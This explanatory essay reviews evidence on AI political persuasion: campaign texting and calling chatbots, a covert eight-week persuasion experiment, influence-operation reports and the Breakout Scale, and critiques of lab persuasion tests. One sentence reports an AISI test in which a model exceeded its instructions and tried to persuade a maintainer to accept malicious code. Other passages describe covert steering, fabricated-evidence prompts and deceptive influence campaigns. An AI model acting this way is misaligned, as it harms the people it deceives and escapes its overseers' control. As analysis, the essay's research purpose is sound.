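Campaigns tried out chatbots on a much larger scale before the US midterm elections in November 2026. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of them had language models text voters, using campaign-approved material. The models recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, used them in his campaign even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

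Few people replied to the campaigns' messages. One campaign reported a reply rate of 1.7%, and only 10–20% of those who replied were still engaged after an hour or more (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, the group Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that its virtual assistant had texted more than 1.1 million people it considered undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, responded.

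Suppose everyone who replies moves by 12.9 points, AI's effect in the 2026 contest with expert persuaders. With a reply rate of 1.7%, the average shift among all the voters the campaign texted is 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points out of 100. Other assumptions give even less:

| Who moves | Share of voters texted | Effect on each | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who replies | 1.7% | 12.9 points | 0.22 points |
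| Everyone who replies, at Wisconsin's rate | 0.9% | 12.9 points | 0.12 points |
| Only people still engaged after an hour | 0.17–0.34% | 12.9 points | 0.02–0.04 points |
| Everyone who replies, when the subject is a presidential candidate | 1.7% | 2–3 points | 0.03–0.05 points |

These are immediate effects, and most of the shift would probably fade within a month or two. The 12.9-point figure also comes from paid participants who typically talked for 14 minutes. Outside the survey, someone whose conversation lasts an hour may have sent only three messages while cooking dinner.

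The calculation leaves out the 98% who don't reply, and they could matter more than the people who do. If just reading the first text moved them by 0.2 points, the total effect would double, but if it annoyed them and moved them 0.2 points the other way, the campaign would gain nothing. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research measures attitude change under forced exposure and ignores whether people see AI outreach as legitimate.

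Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and that Republicans spent about 90% of it, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons, an AI-generated advertisement isn't a conversation, and a shift of 0.2 points would be too small to detect in the results.

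A campaign could measure its chatbot's effect directly, but comparing voters it texted with voters it didn't would be too expensive. Detecting a 0.2-point difference would take survey answers from about 127,000 people in each group, even after adjusting for earlier answers. Copying the Miami canvassing study, which compared only people who had come to the door, would be much cheaper. The campaign would send everyone the same opening text, then randomly assign those who replied to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. Detecting a 4-point effect would take about 320 people per group. At a 1.7% reply rate, that means texting nearly 38,000 voters, or more if some who reply ignore the survey. Multiplying the result by the reply rate gives the average effect of the conversations on everyone the campaign texted, but it leaves out any effect of the opening text.

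### Phone calls from an AI

In a 2026 *PNAS* study, Ethan Busby and colleagues had an AI telephone people and argue with them about politics. They recruited about 4,300 American adults through the survey company Verasight, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. Participants first answered three questions on defence spending and three on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of the two subjects and a caller with a male or female voice.

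*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an account of the study in the Russian newspaper Век, reports that GPT-4o spoke in each call for two or three minutes, using one of 14 synthetic voices. It asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. On average, people moved towards the AI's side, and further on defence than on aid to the poor.

Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, says that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. According to Век, that difference was small and came from an exploratory analysis. Women were more open to persuasion than men, but this is a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign the listener's gender.

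A phone call is closer to how campaigns contact voters than a chat window in a survey. But these participants had joined a survey panel and knew they would be talking to an AI, so the study is weak evidence of how many voters would stay on the line. When a Pennsylvania campaign used an AI caller named Ashley, some voters had thorough conversations but many gave one-word answers, a campaign spokesman said in an article carried by infonews.ca. To measure exposure, a team would have to call a random sample of registered voters and record how many answered, how many stayed after the greeting and how many heard at least one argument.

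### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Texts and calls interrupt people, who can easily ignore them. An AI assistant avoids this problem because its users start the conversations. If whoever controlled a popular assistant had it argue for one side whenever politics came up, it might reach far more people than any campaign.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), released on 26 November, describes the most direct test of this so far. The preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

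| Condition | Effect on attitudes | Effect on a yes/no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The overt conversation strengthens the design because its 21-point effect makes it unlikely that views on the policy were fixed or that the survey questions were too crude to detect a change. The effect is also close to those Chen and colleagues found in their immigration surveys, which suggests that survey experiments estimate the effect of an overt conversation fairly well.

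The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and first and final answers correlated at 0.8, its 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09 SD. The top of that range is about a quarter of the overt effect.

#### How often did the subject come up?

The average effect of covert persuasion depends on how many people ever discussed the policy with their chatbot. Very different combinations would produce the same 0.034 SD:

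| Share of people who discussed the policy | Effect on those people | Compared with the overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 SD | About the same |
| 50% | 0.068 SD | About a fifth |
| 100% | 0.034 SD | About a tenth |

If the first row is right, covert persuasion works about as well as overt persuasion, but opportunities for it are rare. A company could then gain influence by having its assistant bring up the subject, though someone would be more likely to notice. If the last row is right, covert persuasion barely works, and creating more opportunities for it would add much less influence.

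Chat logs can help separate these cases. The first time someone mentions the policy, the covert chatbot hasn't yet argued about it, so roughly the same kinds of people should bring it up in the covert group and the unmodified group. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups using only people who brought it up at least once. They would have to use the same rule in both groups to decide what counts as a mention.

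The fading of effects over time may account for part of the gap between covert and overt persuasion. The overt conversation came at the end, whereas some covert arguments may have been weeks old by the final survey. But GPT-4o's effect on policy views in the earlier British experiments had fallen by only about 60% after a month, so fading is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

#### What the experiment leaves open

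Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into overtly persuasive conversations. The results support this conclusion for an assistant that waits for a subject to come up. They don't rule out larger effects from an assistant that raises the subject itself, promotes many policies at once or has years to persuade someone. Effects might also be larger on people who have no view yet, since the covert chatbot argued against views that participants already held.

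A tiny effect on each user could also add up across many users. With a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.034 SD is about 1 point out of 100. If half of a country's voters used such an assistant and the estimate were exactly right, average opinion would shift by about 0.5 points. That is more than twice the shift from the texting campaign in the most generous example, though the effect per person reached is only about a thirteenth as large. Tappin's argument is therefore reassuring about campaign chatbots but also gives some reason to worry about popular assistants.

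### Could everyday use supply the missing exposure?

Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that malicious actors could gain control of AI systems that people rely on for political information and use them for mass persuasion. The number of people reached would depend partly on how often people ask chatbots about politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week. If each question came from a different American adult, about one adult in 400 would ask one each week, or 2% over eight weeks, which is only slightly higher than the reply rate to campaign texts.

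The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from an AI-marketing company commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. People may also reach political topics through questions about rent or their children's school. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) offers a supporting anecdote in which voters ask whether what ChatGPT said about a candidate is true. They had evidently paid attention to the answer, but they were also checking it.

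Exposure is less of an obstacle when people ask an assistant to help them choose. Someone who asks which laptop to buy has already raised the subject and may act on the answer within minutes. That helps explain why Salvi and colleagues' chatbot could steer so many shoppers towards a sponsored product. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026), Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin describe their study of undisclosed advertising in chatbot replies, in which many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so the shopping experiment is better evidence. An undecided voter who asks an assistant whom to vote for is in a similar position to the shopper, though party loyalty probably makes most voters harder to steer.

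Long relationships with an AI could make each conversation more persuasive. Chen and colleagues predicted in 2025 that chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users grew to trust them and feel attached to them, but they had tested only single conversations. Epstein, Newland and Tang report in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced increasingly large shifts in opinion. They tested 1,488 undecided American voters on simulations of Google search, X and Amazon's Alexa. The research on partisan media found the opposite pattern. Neither result is much help in predicting how an assistant would influence someone who has confided in it for two years. Kalla's experiment comes closer, but eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot may not create that kind of trust.

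Exposure matters much less when the target is one person with the power to do something important. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A 1.7% reply rate might be enough for such a model, because it could write to every maintainer it could find and would need only one to agree.

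## What research on influence operations adds

Researchers who study influence operations start with messages already in circulation, rather than choosing a message and paying people to read it, as in a persuasion experiment. They try to find out who is behind a campaign, who sees it, whether it spreads beyond its own network of accounts, and whether it changes anyone's opinion. They have made good progress on the first three questions and very little on the last. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, pointed out that effects are hard to measure even after a campaign has been exposed. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, wrote that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether they influence public opinion.

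### Output, reach and effect

Output is how much a campaign publishes, reach is how many people see it, and effect is how much it changes what they think or do. Specialists don't use these words consistently. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* notes that impact has different names in different frameworks, such as "effect" and "effectiveness".

AI makes it easy to write many posts, but that doesn't guarantee that many people will see them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operator who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on X, each from a different account. The most popular got over 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The roughly 700-fold gap in followers accounts for most of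 the roughly 2,600-fold gap in views.

Reach is also hard to pin down. These figures all describe the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran around the 2016 US election, with accounts that posed as Americans:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 288 million | Views on Twitter in two and a half months |
| 126 million | Facebook users who could have seen Russian content over two years |
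| 32 million | American Twitter users who had at least one of the posts in their feed over eight months |
| 1.4 million | Likes, retweets, replies and other interactions on Twitter |

The figures come from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), and the 32 million is the paper's own calculation. None of the figures shows how many people read a post, let alone believed it.

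### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often can't survey the people a campaign reached, so many of them measure how far it spread instead. The best-known method is the one that Ben Nimmo, then at the research firm Graphika, published in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts campaigns into six categories. The examples here are invented and concern a soft-drinks company that secretly campaigns against the drinks tax:

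| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Fake accounts complain about the tax in a Facebook group for shopkeepers |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The complaints also appear in parents' groups on Facebook |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Shopkeepers and parents share them on Facebook, X and TikTok |
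| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | A newspaper repeats a false claim about job losses |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A famous footballer repeats the claim |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The government postpones the tax |

OpenAI uses the scale to rate campaigns whose operators it catches using ChatGPT. Most get a 1 or a 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). In October 2026, the company gave a 5 to a Russian operation it calls Dark Clark.

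Dark Clark worked through the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America whose leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. The Russians hired local people to do its research. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees wrote much of what the center published and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators' main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

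Here is how the evidence in Johnson's account fits the scale:

- **Categories 1 to 3:** The campaign used social media in several countries. A TikTok video falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine, and a fake recording had Ukraine's consul insulting Ecuadorians.
- **Category 4:** The operators got stories into mainstream news outlets, and fact-checkers responded to their claims.
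- **Category 5:** During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government publicly denied it.

The last step is debatable. A government that denies a rumour draws more attention to it but doesn't endorse it, as a celebrity might. The denial was also arguably a concrete action, which would put the campaign in Category 6. Either way, the denial is evidence that the rumour reached officials. It doesn't show how many Bolivians believed the rumour, and it may have persuaded some of them that the rumour was false.

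### What the scale leaves out

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents the scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. It wasn't designed to measure attitude change either. Its categories rely on evidence that investigators can observe and verify as soon as a post appears, so it helps them decide quickly which campaigns deserve attention.

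A higher category doesn't imply a larger audience either. The seven tweets came from an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI put the operation in Category 3 because no mainstream outlet picked up its content. Another operation in the same report, which defended an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, had Facebook pages with a few hundred followers and posts that typically got fewer than ten interactions. It reached the low end of Category 4 because some regional news sites had published its articles. The Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed alongside Dark Clark also got a 4, for placing almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, though Johnson reports that many of the articles drew few comments or reactions.

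Private persuasion is a bigger gap in the scale. Suppose a covert chatbot talks to 10,000 people on one messaging app and moves each by 12.9 points, as AI did in the contest with expert persuaders. If none of them mentions the conversation to anyone, the campaign belongs in Category 1. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but not those that work through relationships or by joining a community. Anthropic made a similar point in April 2025, after it found a business using Claude to run fake political personas for clients.

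### Who assigns the scores

Nimmo designed the scale for investigators to use, and no independent body checks their scores. OpenAI scores campaigns that used its own product. It may be tempted to rate them high to show that it catches important campaigns, or low to show that its product does little harm. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) includes OpenAI's score for a campaign against OpenAI itself, in which X accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI gave this and related activity a 1, the lowest score. That is plausible, since most of the posts got little or no engagement, but an outsider would be a better judge.

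The scores can also be wrong. In 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because British websites appeared to have partnered with it. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the operators had probably invented these partnerships and used technical flaws to add material to the sites without permission. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the score to Category 2.

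Developers' reports are good evidence of how operators work, because investigators can read the operators' prompts. They are weaker evidence of reach, since a developer sees only part of a campaign and operators may exaggerate in reports to their bosses. Developers' reports contain almost no evidence about changes in opinion. They also cover only detected campaigns, and undetected ones may be more successful.

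### Russian tweets and the 2016 election

Eady and colleagues tried to test directly whether people exposed to more Russian posts on Twitter changed their views differently. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again shortly before the election, and collected the posts in these users' feeds. After the election, YouGov asked the users how they had voted.

Exposure was extremely uneven. The published totals imply roughly these averages:

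| Users | Share of Russian posts seen | Posts per person over eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (about 15 people) | 70% | 32,000 |
| Next 9% (about 135 people) | 28% | 1,400 |
| Other 90% (about 1,350 people) | 2% | 10 |

Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed had about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

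The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in policy views, perceived polarisation or votes. They estimated a vote shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him.

They compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which makes the upper end of the interval look large enough to matter. But the estimate applies to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If 0.78% of them had switched from Clinton to Trump, and they were as likely to vote as anyone else, his margin would have grown by 0.78 × 0.21 × 2, or about 0.3 points. (The 2 is there because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.)

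That calculation assumes the estimate is unbiased. The main problem with the study is that it may be biased, because nobody randomly assigned who saw the Russian posts. Suppose the posts moved people 2 points towards Trump, but those who saw the most were also on Twitter all day and saw news that moved them 2 points away from him. The study would find no link, even though the posts had worked. Eady and colleagues say that their estimates can't confidently be called causal.

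There are other reasons why a null result like this is weak evidence of no effect:

- **Small effects could escape notice.** For policy views and perceived polarisation, the researchers could rule out links larger than 0.2 SD on all but one of 18 outcomes. The covert chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment had an estimated effect of 0.034 SD, which would fit easily within that limit.
- **Being in a feed isn't the same as being read.** Counting people as exposed when they scrolled past a post tends to shrink any link towards zero.
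- **The people exposed were unusual.** A campaign that reached undecided voters might have had a larger effect than one that mostly reached Trump's supporters.
- **The study covers only Twitter posts.** It leaves out other platforms, hacked emails and the effect of the scandal itself, which may have weakened Americans' trust in their elections.

The exposure data are better evidence than the null result, because ten posts in eight months, among thousands from other sources, are unlikely to change many people's votes.

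### Testing real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of propaganda on readers in a preregistered experiment on Americans. It compared articles from real covert campaigns with articles on the same themes by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles therefore had about 83% of the original's effect (19.1 percentage points compared with 23.0). When a person improved the prompt or threw out the worst articles, GPT-3's articles were more persuasive and, under some conditions, matched the original.

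Today's models write much better, so the comparison probably understates what AI can do now. But researchers measured the 23-point effect in people they had asked to read an article, not in the original campaigns' audiences.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a real campaign that had adopted AI. They compared articles from DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia, before and after it began using AI to produce them. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a preregistered survey experiment, the researchers showed people randomly selected articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

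The finding on output comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the site, such as a bigger budget, might explain part of the increase. The survey experiment is stronger evidence on persuasiveness, although failing to find a drop doesn't prove there was none. Neither measures how many people changed their minds because of DC Weekly. If the site doubled its output but the same people spent the same time reading it, its influence might not have grown.

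### What experimenters can borrow

Most of the largest AI persuasion experiments test conversations of about ten minutes, but the influence operations in OpenAI's reports mostly produced short comments, news articles, memes and fake recordings. Researchers studying covert campaigns should test those formats, preferably using real examples, as Goldstein's and Wack's teams did.

An experiment should also vary who seems to be speaking. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. To measure how much such a disguise adds to persuasion, a team could show everyone the same article against the drinks tax and randomise whether it appears to come from a soft-drinks company,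 an independent institute or no named source. The difference in persuasion between the company and institute versions is the effect of hiding the sponsor. Most AI persuasion studies can't measure this because they present their chatbot only as a chatbot, although the Zurich accounts on Reddit claimed many identities.

People also tend to encounter a real campaign briefly and repeatedly. They are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) tested a tactic based on this effect, in which many accounts post the same message. It compared exact copies with versions reworded by ChatGPT. Only the reworded versions made people think that more of the public shared the false belief, but on most outcomes the two hardly differed.

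A more realistic study could show separate groups 0, 10 or 100 posts over eight weeks, mixed in with ordinary news. It would need about 4,900 people per group to detect an effect as small as the one in Kalla's covert condition, even after adjusting for baseline answers that correlate at 0.8 with the final ones.

Some campaigns don't try to change anyone's mind about an issue. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that some adversaries see confusion and mistrust as ends in themselves. OpenAI described a Chinese operation in February 2026 whose staff spread a fake obituary of a living dissident and claimed to have filed thousands of false reports against another to get his X account restricted. The account was restricted when OpenAI checked, but the company couldn't confirm why. In another Chinese operation, OpenAI found that the only replies to a post often came from the operators' own accounts,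 which might make an unpopular opinion look popular.

These goals need different outcome measures:

| Goal | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Changing minds | Attitudes and actions, compared with a control group |
| Confusion | Whether people can still tell true claims from false ones, and whether they trust accurate sources less |
| Apparent consensus | What share of the public people think holds the view |
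| Harassment | Whether the targets post less, leave a platform or avoid certain subjects |

Suppose fake comments against the drinks tax don't change people's own ratings of the tax but lower their estimate of public support from 50% to 35%. A standard persuasion study would find no effect. A politician who reads the same comments might still drop the tax, and some supporters might stop defending it in public.

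Researchers can't ethically randomise harassment. They could instead measure how much dissidents' posting changes after an attack, and compare that with the change over the same weeks among similar dissidents who weren't attacked. This evidence would be observational and have the same weakness as the Twitter study, since operators may choose to attack people just as they become more outspoken.

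## Judging studies led by machine-learning teams

Researchers who study covert campaigns can observe real audiences but can rarely experiment on them. A machine-learning team can repeat an experiment thousands of times, but the only audience is often another model. Developers use such tests to judge how dangerous a model is before release, so it matters what the scores mean.

### Anthropic's 250-word arguments

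In April 2024, Anthropic published a test of how persuasive its Claude models were. Its researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as ethical rules for exploring space, with two opposing claims per topic. Five Claude models each wrote arguments of about 250 words for all 56 claims. Three people per claim did the same, competing for a bonus. Participants rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument for it and rated it again. The study had 3,832 participants, and three of them read each argument.

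The main finding was that Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the five models, was about as persuasive as the human writers. The human arguments scored highest, but the gap was not statistically significant. Each model wrote under four prompts, producing 224 arguments that received 672 ratings, compared with 168 arguments and 504 ratings for the humans. If changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.12 points on the seven-point scale, or 2 points out of 100. The study could therefore have missed a small human lead, but probably not one as large as the 4.6 points by which AI later beat elite debaters.

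Anthropic pointed out that its human writers weren't experts in persuasion. The AI score is also an average over four prompts, and someone trying to mislead people would use only the most persuasive one. That was the "deceptive" prompt, which allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources. Anthropic saw a possible link between persuasiveness and misinformation, but the prompt may have worked because it produced more statistics, true or not. In the 2025 British experiments, a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one told to supply facts.

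The control condition is the weakest part of the design. Participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly moved. This shows that people weren't changing their answers regardless of what they read, but not how far ratings of space policy would drift without an argument, because people are less sure of their views on that subject. A standard control group would have rated the same 56 claims twice, with a neutral text in between. Without that group, the size of each effect is uncertain, but the comparison between Claude and the humans is much more reliable, since any drift would affect both.

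Anthropic itself listed other limits. Most people's ratings changed by one point or not at all, perhaps because their first answer anchored the second. Some people may have reported a change in order to seem open to persuasion. The study didn't measure whether anyone acted differently or still held the new view later.

Anthropic also reported that each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. Generations can differ in training as well as size, so this doesn't show that size was responsible. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) concluded that making models still larger would make single messages only slightly more persuasive. The two findings are compatible if better post-training produced much of Anthropic's trend.

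### OpenAI's percentile and its two games

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for a model called o1, describes four persuasion tests:

| Test | Who or what responded | Sample | Result for o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | People who graded replies to forum posts from 1 to 5 | 3,000 grades | Beat a human reply about 80–90% of the time |
| Political messages | People who picked the more persuasive of two short posts | Not stated | Beat GPT-4o 47.1% of the time, before safety measures |
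| MakeMePay | GPT-4o, playing someone who has just received $100 | 1,000 conversations | Got a payment in 27% of them and 4% of the money |
| MakeMeSay | GPT-4o, unaware that it was in a game | 32 conversations per codeword | About 20% better than GPT-4o in the same role |

The first test uses posts from r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich researchers ran their secret experiment. OpenAI had models reply to old posts, without publishing the replies on the forum, and separate evaluators graded how persuasive each reply seemed. The test therefore measures opinions about an argument rather than a change in anyone's attitude, including the original poster's.

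OpenAI's result is the chance that a random model reply gets a higher grade than a random human reply, though OpenAI calls it a percentile. If grades for both kinds of reply follow bell curves with equal spread, a score of 85 means that the average model reply beats about 93% of human replies. OpenAI's threshold for clearly superhuman performance, a score above 95, is stricter than it sounds because the average model reply would have to beat 99% of human replies.

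The score also doesn't measure how much more persuasive the model is. If every human reply would move readers by 1 point and every model reply by 1.1, a perfect judge would give the model a score of 100 for an advantage of a tenth of a point. Ties also complicate the score, because evaluators had only five grades to choose from and OpenAI's definition doesn't cover how to count ties. If the model wins 70% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 10%, its score is 70 if ties count as losses and 80 if they count as half a win.

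The human baseline is vague too. OpenAI describes it as "existing persuasive human responses", which could mean typical replies or the forum's best. Because the forum is public, the models' training data may also include some of the posts and their winning replies.

In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another. The released version of o1 got paid slightly more often than the version without safety measures (27% compared with 24%) but took less money overall (4% compared with 5%). The released version therefore got roughly $15 per payment and the other $21, so which version did better depends on the measure. The difference in how often they got paid has a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points, so it may be due to chance.

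MakeMeSay gives a model a codeword, such as "crate", and has it try to steer another model into saying the word. It wins only if the other model can't guess the codeword afterwards. This is a reasonable test of covert steering, but the other model can say "crate" without giving anything up or changing a belief. OpenAI valued the game partly because models don't refuse to play it, whereas the released o1 refused to write the political messages.

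### What the laboratories report in 2026

OpenAI rated o1 a "medium" persuasion risk and stopped tracking persuasion four months later. Its GPT-6.2 system card still doesn't include persuasion among the tracked risks.

Anthropic now tests whether a model can run a whole influence campaign. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, came out on 1 September and uses two tiers of risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

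These are the median scores, out of 32, for versions of the models with reduced safety training:

| Model | Discouraging a candidate's voters | Inflaming social divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. In July, Anthropic had judged that Opus 5 was well short of being able to run an autonomous operation. In the second scenario, the two models' scores differed by only 2.5 points.

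In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) asked what result would have triggered the company's next biology threshold, and called its judgments on catastrophic risks "a function of vibes", though usually good ones. The same question applies to influence campaigns, since the September card doesn't give the range of scores for Tier 2. The November card still has a section on such campaigns.

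### Model judges

A model judge is a language model used instead of people to rate how persuasive a text is. It is cheap, but a text can sound persuasive without changing anyone's mind. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models’ Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, tested how persuasive the wording becomes when models rewrite a text to be more or less persuasive, or simply paraphrase it. Persuasive wording is a property of the text, and measuring its effect on readers would still require an experiment.

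Some researchers check a model's judgments against human decisions. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used past debates, with data on people's votes and personal traits, to test whether models could tell strong arguments from weak ones and predict which arguments would appeal to whom. Votes are a better standard than another model's opinion, though a person can vote for the better debater without being persuaded.

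In 2024, Anthropic tried to replicate its human study using models in place of participants, including the shift in views after an argument, and found that the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". It suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding that the task needs. Newer models may do better, but a team that uses one to score persuasion has to show that it does.

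A judge trained on real attitude change can be useful. Hackenburg and colleagues used one to pick their chatbots' replies, and it helped open-source models much more than leading commercial ones, whose replies were already good. The team measured these gains on new participants instead of relying on the judge's predictions.

### Simulated listeners

A simulated listener is a model that plays the person being persuaded, like GPT-4o in OpenAI's two games. Bozdag et al. (2025) built *Persuade Me If You Can*, in which models try to persuade each other, as an alternative to slow and expensive human ratings. They also measure how easily each model is persuaded. This is useful to know as models increasingly deal with one another, but it doesn't establish how easily people are persuaded.

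Akbulut and colleagues, whose own study used human participants, argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, so a benchmark alone can't measure it. They say that many benchmarks use only games or staged attacks, which leave out the open-ended situations where people get hurt, and that a test with simulated users is only as realistic as the simulation.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) raises a broader concern from psychology. He objects to the untested assumption that patterns in a model's answers carry the same weight as patterns in people's. (This is Zhicheng Lin of Yonsei University, not the Lin who led the voter experiments.) He cites a study in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. In another, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. A model used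 as a simulated listener might therefore appear to change its mind because of a change in formatting.

Lin allows for simulation but says it has to reproduce the answers or experimental effects found in a particular group of people, and keep doing so when researchers change the format of the prompt or task. For persuasion, a team could take 50 issues with known human effects and check whether simulated listeners move most on the issues where people did. Matching the average isn't enough, because a model that shifts by 9 points on every issue would match the British average without predicting which issues move people most. The human results should also be newer than the model's training data, or the model may have memorized them.

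### Forum awards

On r/ChangeMyView, the person who posted an opinion can give a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. The Zurich researchers measured success by these deltas. Unlike OpenAI's grades, a delta comes from the person the reply is trying to persuade.

A delta is a poster's public report of having changed their mind, and people often misjudge whether they have, as Jordan and colleagues' surveys showed. It also doesn't record how far the poster moved, and a poster may award one to be gracious. Without a control group, we can't tell how many posters would have softened anyway after a day of arguing. The forum also attracts people who ask for opposing arguments, so a 10% delta rate there doesn't mean a chatbot would persuade 10% of voters.

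### One listener, a thousand conversations

Sample size is another problem with simulated listeners. Asking one person the same question 1,000 times teaches a team a lot about that person and very little about the public. MakeMePay has this problem because GPT-4o was the only listener in all 1,000 conversations.

Suppose a tenth of the variation in outcomes comes from who the listener is. The number of independent listeners that a sample is worth is then n ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (m − 1)), where n is the number of conversations and m is the number per listener:

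| Design | Conversations | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, once each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 models, 100 times each | 1,000 | 92 |
| 1 model, 1,000 times | 1,000 | 10 |

Even the last row is too optimistic, because a team with one listener can't estimate how much listeners differ. Adding models wouldn't help much with a claim about humans, because the sample would still consist of models. Giving one model 1,000 invented biographies solves the problem only if the team shows that the characters differ in the ways real people do.

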